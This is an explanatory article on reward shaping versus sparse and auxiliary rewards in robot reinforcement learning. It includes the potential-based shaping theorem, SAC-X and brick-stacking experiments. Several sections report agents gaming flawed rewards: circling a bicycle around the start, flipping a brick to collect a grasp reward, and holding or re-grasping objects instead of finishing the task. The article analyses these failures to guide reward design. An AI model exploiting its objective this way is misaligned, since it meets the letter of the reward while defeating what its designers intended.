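# Why reward shaping needs retuning for each task, and sparse auxiliary rewards as an alternative

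## Sparse rewards, shaping rewards and auxiliary rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts, a program gives the outcome a numerical score called the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the machine's behaviour so that it collects more reward. For many robot tasks, the reward is easy to define but hard to earn. If an arm gets a point only when one block stands on another, it may never get the point by chance, and without the point it has nothing to learn from. Engineers commonly add extra rewards for progress, such as a small reward for moving the hand towards the block. This is called reward shaping, and extra rewards that work for one object or task often need adjusting for the next. In 2018 a team at Google DeepMind proposed Scheduled Auxiliary Control (SAC-X) as an alternative. In SAC-X, the robot practises many simple skills, each with its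 own reward, and the reward for the task itself is not shaped.

### The basic terms, in one task

*Learning by Playing* (Riedmiller, Hafner and colleagues, 2018), the paper that introduced SAC-X, begins with a stacking task in simulation. A Kinova Jaco arm has to put a red cube with sides of 5 centimetres on a green block of 5 by 5 by 8 centimetres. Both objects start at random places on a table of 60 by 30 centimetres, and the hand starts 10 to 20 centimetres above the table with its fingers open. Each attempt, or *episode*, lasts 18 seconds, divided into 360 steps of 50 milliseconds.

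The *state* describes the situation at one step. Here it consists of 56 numbers, including the angles and velocities of the joints, the readings of the touch sensors in the fingers and the positions of the two objects. An *action* is the controller's command at that step, which consists of nine velocities, one for each of the six arm joints and three finger joints. A *policy* is the rule that turns states into actions. Here a neural network computes a probability distribution over actions and the controller samples an action from it, so the same state can lead to slightly different movements.

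The quantity that a policy has to maximise is the *discounted return*, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$R = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is a number a little below 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a point that arrives 100 steps from now counts for about 0.37. A *value function* gives the return that a policy can expect from a given state, and an action-value function, usually written $Q(s,a)$, gives the return it can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Value functions are how credit reaches the early moves. Closing the fingers around the cube earns nothing in itself, but once the arm has stacked the cube a few times, the estimate of $Q$ for a good grasp rises, because stacking sometimes follows it.

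A *replay buffer* is a store of past steps (state, action, reward, next state) from which the algorithm draws samples to learn from, often many times over. *Off-policy learning* means improving one policy from experience that other policies collected. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated Jaco arm to stack Lego bricks. They valued off-policy learning because robot time is expensive and the networks can go through many updates for every step the robot takes. SAC-X also needs it so that each policy can learn from steps taken under another. In *Learning by playing*, DeepMind's plain-language account of the method, Riedmiller and Hafner (2018) give the example of an arm that is only trying to pick up or move an object and happens to stack it. The stacking policy can learn from this accident even though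 another policy was in control.

### A reward that is almost always zero

The reward for the task that the designer wants done is the *external reward*. In the stacking task it is also a *sparse reward*, one that is zero everywhere except in a small region of states. Riedmiller and colleagues define it by a goal state $s_g$, a distance $d$ and a small tolerance $\varepsilon$:

$$r(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } d(s, s_g) \le \varepsilon \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

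The distance does not have to cover the whole state. For stacking, it can include the cube's position relative to the block and leave out the angle of the elbow. The simulator uses a simpler test: the reward is 1 if the red cube touches another object in the scene but not the robot or the ground. An arm holding the cube on top of the block therefore earns nothing until it lets go. The reward does not depend on how the arm grasps the cube or what route it takes to carry it. By contrast, a *dense reward*, such as one that grows as the hand approaches the cube, varies over most states.

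An untrained arm can find the rewarding region only by accident. The hand has to reach the cube, close on it at a workable angle, lift it, bring it over the block, lower it and open. Suppose the arm already held the cube at the right height and let go over a random point of the table. The cube could stay on the green block only if its centre came down over the block's top face, which measures 25 or 40 square centimetres, depending on how the block lies. The table measures 1,800 square centimetres, so the chance is roughly one in 72 or one in 45. An untrained arm's chance is lower still, because some cubes would bounce off and the arm would first have to grasp and lift the cube.

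Random commands also tend to cancel out. A joint turning in one direction at its maximum speed of 0.8 radians per second would cover about 14 radians in an episode if nothing stopped it. If the controller instead draws a new random velocity at every step, the joint typically ends up about 0.4 radians (25 degrees) from where it began. Noise that drifts smoothly from step to step sweeps the arm further, but that alone is far from enough to grasp an object.

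A sparse reward can prevent learning altogether, rather than just slow it, because a near miss scores the same as waving in the air. As long as the replay buffer contains only zero rewards, the action-value function that fits the data is zero for every action in every state, so no action looks better than any other and the algorithm has no direction in which to change the policy. Riedmiller and colleagues ran deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a standard off-policy algorithm that explores by adding noise to its actions, on the stacking reward alone, and its learning curve stayed flat. They attributed the failure to exploration, because random movement produced a stack too rarely for DDPG to gather the data it needed. The difficulty of finding any reward to learn from is called the *exploration problem*.

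### Three uses of an extra reward

The obvious remedy is to reward something the arm can achieve early on. Designers have done this in at least three ways, which differ in the policy that has to maximise the extra reward.

In *shaping*, the designer adds the extra reward $f_t$ to the external reward $r_t$, and a single policy maximises the sum:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t (r_t + f_t)\Big]$$

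where $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over episodes in which policy $\pi$ is in control. Anca, Thomas and colleagues (2022), in *Achieving Goals using Reward Shaping and Curriculum Learning*, used a weighted sum of seven terms to train a simulated Franka Panda arm to stack three cubes. Reaching the goal had a weight of 150, and so did a one-time bonus for each sub-goal. The distance from the cubes to their goals and the distance from the hand to the cubes each had a weight of 5. The rest were penalties, for wasteful movement, for touching the table and for tilting the hand.

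In such a total, a point for nearness counts as much as a point for stacking, so if the arm can collect more by hovering beside the cube than by stacking it, hovering is the correct solution to the problem as the designer wrote it. In one of Anca and colleagues' training set-ups, the arm placed the first cube correctly and then used the second cube to push it away, because finishing would have started a new episode, and new episodes begin with a stretch of negative reward. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that an added reward leaves the best policies unchanged if it equals the change in some function's value from one state to the next, but the distance terms in the seven-part sum do not have that form.

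SAC-X keeps the rewards apart. At every step the program computes a whole list of them: the external reward for stacking, and *auxiliary rewards* for such things as touching something with the fingers, moving the cube or bringing the two objects within 10 centimetres of each other. Each reward has its own policy, which Riedmiller and colleagues call an *intention*, and each intention maximises the return from its own reward and no other:

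$$\max_{\pi_i} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_i}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r^{(i)}_t\Big] \quad \text{for each reward } i$$

A scheduler decides which intention controls the arm during each part of an episode, and every intention learns from the experience of all the others. At the end of training, a designer who wants a stacking robot takes the stacking intention. That intention was never trained to maximise the reward for touching, so the designer doesn't have to decide how much weight to give touching relative to stacking. Touching can still influence stacking through the experience it adds to the replay buffer and through the lower network layers that all the intentions share.

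SAC-X is unrelated to Soft Actor-Critic, an algorithm abbreviated SAC that appeared within two months of it. *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) trains one policy on one reward plus a bonus for entropy, that is, for acting as randomly as the task permits. Both methods learn off-policy and include an entropy term, but Soft Actor-Critic has no auxiliary rewards or scheduler.

The remaining use of extra reward leaves the choice of actions alone and trains only the *features*, the internal description of the input that the lower layers of a network compute. Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks*, did this with an agent for Atari games and three-dimensional mazes, which they named UNREAL. They laid a grid over the screen image and gave each cell a policy whose reward was the amount of change in that cell's pixels.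 These pixel policies never make a move. The main policy, which maximises the external reward, plays the whole game, but it shares its lower layers with the pixel policies, and a picture of the screen that is good for predicting how actions change it turns out to be useful for playing as well. The joint objective is

$$\max_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R] + \lambda \sum_{c} \mathbb{E}_{\pi_c}\big[R^{(c)}\big]$$

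where $\theta$ stands for all the network's parameters, $c$ runs over the auxiliary rewards and $\lambda$ is their weight. At first sight this resembles shaping, since there is a sum and a weight. But each return in it belongs to a different policy. If the policies shared no parameters, the sum would fall apart into separate problems and the auxiliary rewards would make no difference to the main policy at all.

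In the mazes, UNREAL averaged 87% of an expert human's score, against 54% for the same base agent without the additions. Those additions also included practice at predicting the next reward and extra training of the value function. Auxiliary tasks can also distort the agent's features, because they train layers that the policy shares. The survey *Dealing with Sparse Rewards in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) conjectures, without presenting it as an experimental finding, that too large a weight on pixel change could tilt the features towards whatever flickers most, and so indirectly draw the agent to random, noisy parts of its world. Better features also wouldn't produce the robot arm's first stack of blocks, which the stacking policy would still have to come upon through its own movements.

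An agent that falls between UNREAL and SAC-X shows how much shared features can still do. In *The Intentional Unintentional Agent*, Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2017) simulated a fist that slides over a tabletop and pushes blocks. They automatically generated rewards from simple relations such as "near" and "north of", 18 of them for a scene with two blocks, and trained one policy for each reward, with shared lower layers. In the experiments they report, the fist followed only the policy for a hard task, and the other policies learned from its experience. The agent learned to bring the two blocks together much faster with all 18 rewards than with one. On a harder task, moving three blocks to a pad in the corner, it failed with one reward and succeeded with 7 and with 43.

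The auxiliary policies in that playroom helped even though they never controlled the agent. Riedmiller and colleagues tested a similar arrangement on their own stacking task, and the agent learned there too, though later and less reliably than SAC-X. They suppose that the shared layers bias the arm towards touching and lifting the cube. They name UNREAL and Cabi's agent as their main inspiration, and add a scheduler that lets the auxiliary intentions move the arm.

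### What needs explaining

Shaping requires the designer to choose in advance how much weight each hint gets relative to the goal, and those weights can stop working when the task changes. Anca and colleagues replaced their cubes with Tetris-like pieces of the same volume, which offered less surface to grip. The arm at first failed to learn a good policy in the time that had been enough for cubes. Results improved after they enlarged the network and added an eighth term, a reward for having the hand at the object. *Retuning* means changing a reward's terms, thresholds or weights like this so that learning works on a new task. Riedmiller and colleagues predict the same problem for their second task, in which the arm stacks a banana-shaped object. They write that a shaped reward "would require careful re-tuning", whereas SAC-X could keep the auxiliary rewards it had used for the cube. They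 did not test this prediction by training a shaped agent on the banana.

The first question is why shaping has to be retuned for each task. The cause could be careless design, which more skill would fix, or something inherent in adding hints to a goal. The second is whether auxiliary rewards avoid this problem, and whether they do so without *bias*, meaning any pull on the final behaviour away from what the external reward alone would favour. Riedmiller and colleagues hold that a shaped reward inevitably biases the solutions an agent can find, while an agent with a sparse reward remains free to discover better ones. Given the 1999 proof, "inevitably" is too strong. SAC-X keeps its rewards separate, but someone still has to choose the auxiliary ones, and the stacking intention still learns from whatever the other intentions made the arm do.

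## When an added reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged

An added reward can lead to bad behaviour even when it encourages progress towards the goal. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it earned reward on the half of each circle that brought it closer to the goal and lost none on the other half. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell used this result as an example of a faulty reward and worked out which added rewards can never cause the problem.

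### A loop that pays better than the task

The same fault appears in a stacking task small enough to work out by hand. A cube is on the table (state A), in the hand (state B) or on top of a block (state C). From A, the arm can grasp the cube, which leads to B. From B, it can drop the cube and return to A, hold on and stay in B, or stack the cube, which leads to C, gives a reward of 3 and ends the episode. Every move takes one step and always works, and γ is 0.9. With no added reward, grasping and then stacking is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from A, because the reward comes on the second step, while never stacking is worth 0.

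Now the designer adds a bonus of 1 for each grasp. Stacking is worth 1 + 2.7 = 3.7. But an arm that grasps the cube, drops it and grasps it again collects the bonus on every other step, for as long as it likes:

$$1 + 0.9^2 + 0.9^4 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - 0.81} \approx 5.26$$

So the best policy for this reward never stacks anything.

The remedy is to take the bonus back when the arm stops holding the cube. The designer gives each state a number Φ, its *potential*. Here Φ(B) = 1 and Φ(A) = Φ(C) = 0. The added reward for a move from state $s$ to state $s'$ is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which is 0.9 for a grasp and −1 for a drop. The drop happens one step after the grasp, so it is discounted to 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9, and each round of the loop adds a total of zero. Stacking also incurs the −1, because the arm lets go of the cube, so its value from A is 0.9 + 0.9 × (3 − 1) = 2.7, the same as without shaping.

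The γ in the formula is easy to overlook. If the designer uses the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s), a grasp adds 1 and a drop subtracts 1, but the drop comes a step later, so its penalty is discounted to 0.9. Each round of grasping and dropping therefore gains 0.1, measured from the start of that round, and repeating it forever is worth 0.53.

| Reward added to the task reward | Grasp and drop forever | Grasp and hold forever | Grasp and stack |
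|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 2.7 |
| 1 for each grasp | 5.26 | 1 | 3.7 |
| γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) | 0 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Φ(s′) − Φ(s) | 0.53 | 1 | 2.8 |

With the plain difference, stacking is still the best behaviour, but only because its reward of 3 is large. If the reward for stacking were less than 1, the arm would get more reward by picking up the cube and holding it.

### The theorem and its proof

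Ng and his co-authors proved that this works in general. Their setting is a *Markov decision process*, the standard model of a reinforcement learning task, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the action. Take any such process with a reward $R$, choose any function Φ of the state, and add

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The policies that are optimal for $R + F$ are then exactly the policies that are optimal for $R$.

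To see why, follow the agent along any path $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$ and add up the discounted shaping rewards:

$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big] + \gamma\big[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big] + \gamma^2\big[\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)\big] + \dots$$

The potential of $s_1$ appears as $+\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ when the agent arrives there and as $-\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ when it leaves. The same happens with every state in between, so the sum telescopes, and after $T$ steps only the two ends remain:

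$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to zero as the path goes on, and the total is −Φ(s₀). That number depends on where the agent started and on nothing it did afterwards. Chance in the outcomes of actions makes no difference, because the total is the same on every path and therefore also on average. So for every policy π, good or bad, shaping lowers the value by the same amount:

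$$V'_\pi(s) = V_\pi(s) - \Phi(s), \qquad Q'_\pi(s,a) = Q_\pi(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

The primes mark values under the shaped reward. Shaping subtracts the same Φ(s) from the value of every action in a state, so the best action stays the best. The differences in value between policies also stay the same, so a policy that is nearly optimal for the shaped reward is nearly optimal for the original one.

When an episode ends, the leftover $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ disappears only if the designer has set Φ to zero in every terminal state. Otherwise the agent can gain by ending the episode where the potential is high. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, applied this rule in a grid world with a limit of 324 steps per episode. An episode that runs out of time does not end in a terminal state, so a leftover remains, but with their γ of 0.99 it is at most about 4%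 of the largest potential. They also point out that the 1999 theorem concerns policies that use the whole state. Since the telescoping sum holds on every path, the comparison between policies also applies to an agent that observes only part of its surroundings, such as a robot with a camera.

### In what sense the form is necessary

The second half of the theorem is that any added reward without the potential-based form makes the agent's best behaviour wrong in some task. According to the abstract of *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, other changes to the reward may lead to suboptimal policies "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP" (the Markov decision process). Potential-based rewards are therefore the only safe choice for a designer who knows nothing about how the world responds to actions or about the task reward.

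A designer who does know the task has more freedom. In the cube example, a bonus of $b$ per grasp makes the loop worth $b/0.19$ and stacking worth $b + 2.7$. Stacking is worth more as long as $b$ is below about 0.63, so a bonus of 0.5 is harmless there although it isn't potential-based. If the block is further away and the arm needs ten steps instead of one to carry the cube to it, the limit drops to about 0.25, and a bonus of 0.5 keeps the arm from ever stacking. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) extends the 1999 result by characterising all the reward changes that preserve the optimal policies of a given task.

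A common compromise is to give a bonus only once. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a study of reward functions written by large language models, notes that bonuses given at every step can make it worthwhile for the agent to delay finishing the task. A one-time bonus for a milestone cannot accumulate this way, though it can still change which route the agent prefers. In the cube example, with a single bonus of 1 for the first grasp, stacking would still earn much more reward than the loop. But if the arm could also get the cube onto the block by a quicker route, such as pushing it up a ramp, a large enough grasping bonus would make it pick the cube up anyway.

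### Shaping as a first guess

Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, and in Q-learning it is equivalent to choosing different initial estimates. Q-learning keeps a table of estimates $Q(s,a)$ and corrects one entry after each step. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares a learner that starts with every entry at zero and receives the shaping reward with one that starts each entry at Φ(s) and receives no shaping reward. Given the same experience, both tables change by the same amounts throughout.

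The first grasp in the cube example shows how. The shaped learner receives 0.9 for the move from A to B, and the entries for B are still zero, so its error is 0.9. The unshaped learner receives nothing, but its entries for B start at 1, and a discounted 1 is also 0.9. In general, write $\Delta(s,a)$ for the total change in an entry so far. For both learners, the error after a step with task reward $r$ is

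$$r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma \max_{a'} \Delta(s',a') - \Delta(s,a).$$

The shaped learner gets the two Φ terms from its reward, and the unshaped learner gets them from its starting table. Their errors are therefore equal, so they make equal corrections, and by induction the changes to their tables remain equal. The two tables always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. Most rules for choosing actions depend only on the differences between action values within a state, so the two learners also behave alike under these rules. They include always taking the action with the highest estimated value, taking it except for an occasional random action, and drawing actions with probabilities that rise with their estimated value.

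A potential is therefore a first guess at the value of each state, which the agent corrects from experience. This is why a wrong Φ cannot change the optimum but can waste a great deal of time. Wiewiora drew on earlier results about starting values in tasks where an agent must find a goal. If the starting values are too low, the time to first reach the goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. If they are too high and actions have predictable effects, the time grows only polynomially, because the agent lowers its estimate of each action it tries and moves on to those it hasn't tried. The theorem applies in both cases. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) states that a bad Φ can slow learning by any amount, by steering exploration away from the useful states.

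The ideal potential Φ would be the task's own optimal value function, $V^*$, which in the cube example is 2.7 in A, 3 in B and 0 in C. Grasping would then earn 0.9 × 3 − 2.7 = 0 and stacking 3 − 3 = 0, while dropping the cube would earn −0.57 and holding on to it −0.3. Each mistake brings an immediate penalty, so the arm could choose well without looking beyond the next step. A designer who knew $V^*$ would already have solved the task, so in practice Φ is an estimate, which can help even when it is far from $V^*$.

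One of the test tasks in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* shows what goes into such an estimate. An agent in a grid has to pick up four numbered flags in order and then go to a goal. The potential was

$$\Phi(s) = -\frac{5 - n - 0.5}{5}\, t$$

where $n$ is the number of flags it has picked up so far and $t$ is an estimated number of steps. The fraction is roughly the share of the five legs still to go. The formula needs to know how many flags there are, which ones count and how long the trip takes. If someone adds a flag or changes the order, the old potential still satisfies the theorem, but it becomes a worse guess. The theorem lets a designer reuse a potential on a new task without spoiling the optimum, and promises nothing about whether the robot will learn the new task any faster.

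### What a limited training run finds

Wiewiora proved his result for tables and left continuous states as an open problem. In theory, the same cancellation works for a robot arm, where a neural network estimates the values of continuous states. Khabibullaev and Dandekar show that if the network's value estimate is lower by exactly Φ with shaping than without it, each learning error is the same in both cases. But the network has to learn that shifted function from what the agent can see, and common additions to the algorithm, such as rescaling the rewards, make the match only approximate.

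They then measured how much the choice of Φ matters. Their agent has to cross a 9 by 9 grid to the opposite corner, through the only gap in a line of lava, and it sees only a 7 by 7 or 5 by 5 patch of cells. They trained it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and changed only the reward, with ten runs per condition. One potential used the straight-line distance to the goal and the other the length of the shortest open path. Both satisfy the theorem. With either view, the agent learned faster with the shortest-path potential than with the task reward alone. The straight-line potential made no detectable difference to learning speed, presumably because a straight line to the goal often runs into the lava.

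The straight-line potential more than doubled deaths in lava early in training. Both potentials are negative everywhere except at the end of an episode, where they have to be zero. Falling into lava ends the episode, so a step into lava earns a positive shaping reward. Halfway to the goal, this reward is about 0.5, compared with about 0.12 for the best step in the right direction. The shaping rewards add up to the same total over any whole episode, so dying is never the best policy, but an agent that has just begun training hasn't learned that yet.

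Unrestricted shaping did far worse. In another 20 runs, Khabibullaev and Dandekar rewarded the agent for each increase in potential without penalising decreases, much as Randløv and Alstrøm had done with the bicycle. None of these agents learned the task. The researchers calculated that stepping back and forth between two neighbouring cells forever was worth about 2.0, roughly as much as reaching the goal.

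Even the shortest-path potential sometimes failed. On a similar map with a wall in place of the lava, some runs with the smaller view got stuck in loops and never learned. One possible cause was that the potential was negative, which gave the agent a small positive reward for standing still. The experimenters added a constant to the potential to make this reward negative, but the loops persisted, and their cause remains unclear. Adding a constant to the potential cannot change which policy is best, but *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that other researchers have found it measurably changes how well shaping works with neural networks.

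### Learned progress on real robots

In robot manipulation it is often hard to write down a good Φ by hand. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, trained a vision-language model to estimate it from camera images. The model compares the situation before and after a movement, together with images of the start and the goal, and judges how far the task has advanced or slipped back. From these judgements the program builds a progress estimate Φ between 0 and 1. The training data came from about 3,400 hours of video of real robots, simulations and people. (Other learned progress rewards come up later, among the ways to avoid tuning.)

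The obvious way to use such an estimate is to reward each increase in progress and charge for each decrease, with the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s). Tan and colleagues argue that this rewards stagnation. If one adds up the discounted differences and groups them by state, the total is

$$-\Phi(s_0) + (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{t-1}\,\Phi(s_t).$$

The agent in effect receives a reward at every step in proportion to the progress it has already made, so it can keep collecting reward without ever finishing the task.

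Stacking the cube would still earn the most reward if it were certain to succeed, since progress is highest at the goal, but the attempt can fail. Suppose that progress is 0 with the cube on the table, 0.8 with the cube in the hand and 1 when it is stacked, and that γ is 0.9. When the arm lets go, the cube either lands on the block or falls back to the table, where the arm can pick it up again in one step. If the differences in progress are the only reward, an arm that succeeds in less than about 29% of its tries earns more by holding the cube forever. With γ = 0.99, this threshold falls to about 4%, but it rises to about 72% if the arm needs 100 steps to pick the cube up again and regains the 0.8 only then. Few robots are that reliable early in training. Under a sparse reward, holding the cube earns nothing, so any chance of success is worth taking.

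Tan and colleagues corrected this by putting the discount back and adding a reward for success:

$$r = r_{\text{gold}} + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $r_{\text{gold}}$ is a sparse reward of 1 for completing the task. The shaping terms telescope as before, so the agent can no longer gain reward by waiting in a high-progress state.

They tested the correction on three real manipulation tasks, and the complete system succeeded in 85.0% of attempts on average. Without the policy-invariant shaping, success fell to 41.3%, and the robot tended to reach a "good-enough" state and stay there. This is what we would expect from their argument. The drop is large, but it comes from one system and three tasks.

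Their comparison with sparse rewards also fits the theorem. On ten simulated tasks, the shaped and sparse rewards led to nearly the same final success rate, 81.0% and 79.9%, but agents needed about 395 attempts to reach most of that rate with the shaped reward and about 560 with the sparse one. The gap in success was much wider on eight real-robot tasks, 95.2% against 68.0%, but the sparse baseline there used a different training method, so the reward may not account for all of the gap.

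The theorem guarantees only that the shaping term leaves the best behaviour under $r_{\text{gold}}$ unchanged. In this system, the program gives the success reward when the estimated progress reaches 0.95, without a person checking whether the task is done. If the model classifies a near miss as success, the near miss becomes part of the goal, and the shaping term does not correct the error. In a separate test on 180 recorded attempts, the model classified the outcome correctly in 92.8% of cases.

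The estimate also has to fit the task. Tan and colleagues adjust the model with a single human demonstration before training on a new task. When they skipped this step but kept the potential-based formula, average success on the three tasks fell from 85.0% to 63.2%. They found that the unadjusted model sometimes rewarded poor actions and penalised good ones. Providing one demonstration is much less work than choosing a set of weights by hand, but someone still has to do it for each new task.

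## How hand-designed rewards failed in brick stacking

In 2017, Popov and colleagues at DeepMind taught a simulated arm to stack Lego Duplo bricks using a reward they had designed by hand. The arm eventually stacked reliably, but earlier attempts produced arms that grasped a brick and never stacked it, and one that turned the brick upside down. Four of the researchers, including Hafner and Riedmiller, went on to develop SAC-X the next year.

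### The task and its parts

The simulated arm closely matched a real Jaco arm in the team's laboratory. Each episode lasted 150 steps of 50 milliseconds, so the arm had 7.5 seconds to pick up one brick and stack it on another. The agent received the positions of both bricks and their distances from the *pinch point*, the spot where the fingertips would meet if the hand closed. The agent could work out these distances from its other inputs, but learning took two to three times as many steps when the team left out the distance between the hand and the brick.

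The team first split the task in two. In the grasping half, both bricks started on the table, and the arm got a reward of 1 when the brick it had to grasp was more than 3 centimetres above the table. In the stacking half, the arm started with the brick in its hand and got a reward of 1 for stacking it. A sparse reward was enough for either half. The first successful agents appeared after about 2,000 episodes of grasping and 1,300 of stacking.

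Those figures come from a version of DDPG that updated its networks 40 times for every step of the arm. With the usual single update per step, the agents had made no visible progress on stacking after a million steps, and only a few had learned to grasp. The same reward could therefore look adequate or useless depending on the number of updates per step.

### Four versions of the reward

On the full task, the sparse reward failed. Popov and colleagues replaced it with a *composite reward*, which pays increasing amounts for successive stages:

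- 0.125 when the pinch point is inside a box around the first brick,
- 0.25 when that brick is at least 3 centimetres above the table,
- 1 when the bricks are stacked.

Two more terms varied smoothly with distance. One rose from 0 to 0.125 as the hand approached the brick, and the other rose from 0.25 to 0.5 as the arm carried the brick towards its place on the second brick. The agent received reward at every step, so stacking reliably earned it more than 100 points in an episode.

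The team compared four versions of this reward and trained ten agents for each condition. They also tried each version with a second set of starting positions, in which some episodes began with the brick already in the hand.

| Reward for | Both bricks on the table at the start | Brick sometimes in the hand at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Stacking only | Learned nothing | Learned nothing |
| Grasping and stacking | Learned to grasp, very slowly | Some agents learned to stack |
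| Reaching, grasping and stacking | Learned to grasp much sooner, but not to stack | Better than from the table alone |
| All three, plus the distance terms | Learned to stack | Learned to stack faster and more reliably |

The agent in the third row learned to pick the brick up but not to stack it. This is puzzling, because an agent that started with the brick in its hand had learned to stack from a sparse reward. Popov and colleagues don't explain the difference. One likely reason is that the arm loses its reward for grasping when it puts the brick down. Another is that the arm may have picked the brick up in a way that made stacking difficult. The team reported both problems among the failures in its design work.

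After training, the arm completed the full task in 95.5% of 1,000 trials from random starting positions. It succeeded in 99.2% of trials when it only had to grasp a brick, and 98.2% when it only had to stack one already in its hand. Learning the full task took fewer than 10 million steps, which 16 robots working in parallel could have collected in less than 10 hours. All of these results are from simulation. The team pointed out that the reward would be harder to compute on a real robot, because someone would have to install equipment to track the bricks.

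### Three rewards that backfired

Popov and colleagues list three unexpected failures in a single sentence and show them in a video. They don't give the exact reward behind each one, so the explanations below are partly reconstructions.

In one case, the rewards for reaching and grasping led the agent to a grasp that was no good for stacking. A grasp counted as successful if the brick was high enough, even if the arm held it at a bad angle or with its fingers in the way of the other brick. In principle, the reward for stacking should correct this, since a good grip leads to more reward later. But the agent can learn that only after it has stacked a few bricks, and by then it may have settled on a grip that makes stacking very unlikely.

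In another case, the arm grasped the brick but didn't stack it. It earned the grasping reward at every step while it held the brick up. To stack the brick, it had to lower it and let go, which ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. As with the progress rewards that Tan and colleagues warned against, holding the brick could earn more than stacking it as long as the arm often missed. The final composite reward didn't fully remove this incentive, since an arm could earn almost 0.5 per step by holding the brick close to its target, but the agents learned to stack anyway.

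In the best-known failure, the arm collected the grasping reward by flipping the brick over without grasping it, because the program measured the brick's height at the wrong point. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), an article about agents that meet the letter of an objective but miss its purpose, identifies that point as the brick's bottom face. The bottom face normally lies on the table, so its height seems a reasonable sign that the arm has lifted the brick, but flipping the brick raises it too.

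*Specification gaming* gives the impression that the reward grew with the height of the brick's bottom face. One reader asked why, in that case, the arm hadn't put the brick upside down on top of the other one, which would have raised the face further. Krakovna replied that the reward was a fixed amount for any height above 3 centimetres. Flipping the brick on the table earned as much as placing it upside down on the other brick, and was easier.

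Krakovna and colleagues write that a fuller description of success would also require the brick's top face to be above its bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the other brick. A designer could easily leave out these conditions before seeing the arm flip a brick. The researchers also argue that such omissions matter more as algorithms improve, because a strong algorithm can find an odd solution that a weak one would have missed.

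Potential-based shaping would have removed the incentive for holding on and flipping, but it wouldn't have fixed the bad grip. The agent kept using that grip because it never tried the better behaviour often enough to learn that it was better.

### Starting closer to the goal

Popov and colleagues also found a way to do without the composite reward. They left the reward sparse and changed where episodes began.

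Starting some episodes with the brick in the hand was not enough, as the first row of the table shows. An agent may learn from such episodes what to do with a brick it is holding, but in the other episodes it still has to reach and grasp the brick by chance. The team therefore spread the starting positions along the whole route. In each episode, a controller that could already do the task first ran for a random number of steps, between one and the number it usually needed to finish. The learning agent took over from there.

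Some of these episodes began just before success, so even an unskilled agent would sometimes stack the brick. Once it had learned to finish from those positions, it could learn from slightly earlier ones, because it only had to reach a position it already knew how to handle. With this method and a reward only for stacking, all the agents learned the full task within a million steps, a tenth of the earlier budget. The team shortened the training episodes to 50 steps but tested the agents on the usual 150.

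This is strong evidence that the sparse reward described the task well enough, and that the agents lacked a way to come across it. However, the method takes more work than the step count suggests, because somebody first has to supply a controller that can stack bricks, and the million steps presumably don't include the experience used to train it. The team suggests that a human demonstrator could replace the controller on a real robot. Either way, the designer no longer has to choose reward values for the intermediate stages, but does have to provide examples of the task.

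### How designers usually arrive at a reward

Popov and colleagues wrote a reward, watched what the arm did and then fixed the reward. This seems to be the usual procedure, though the best evidence comes from outside robot manipulation. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. Eight of the research groups explained how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. The groups wrote a weighted sum, trained an agent, and changed the weights or the terms until the agent drove acceptably.

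At least 13 of the 19 rewards included shaping, such as a bonus for staying near the centre of the lane or a penalty for changing lanes. Shaping like this is usually sensible, but the lane-change penalty also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. Knox and colleagues looked closely at eight of the shaped rewards. None of the eight publications separated the shaping from the task reward or discussed whether the shaping changed the best policy.

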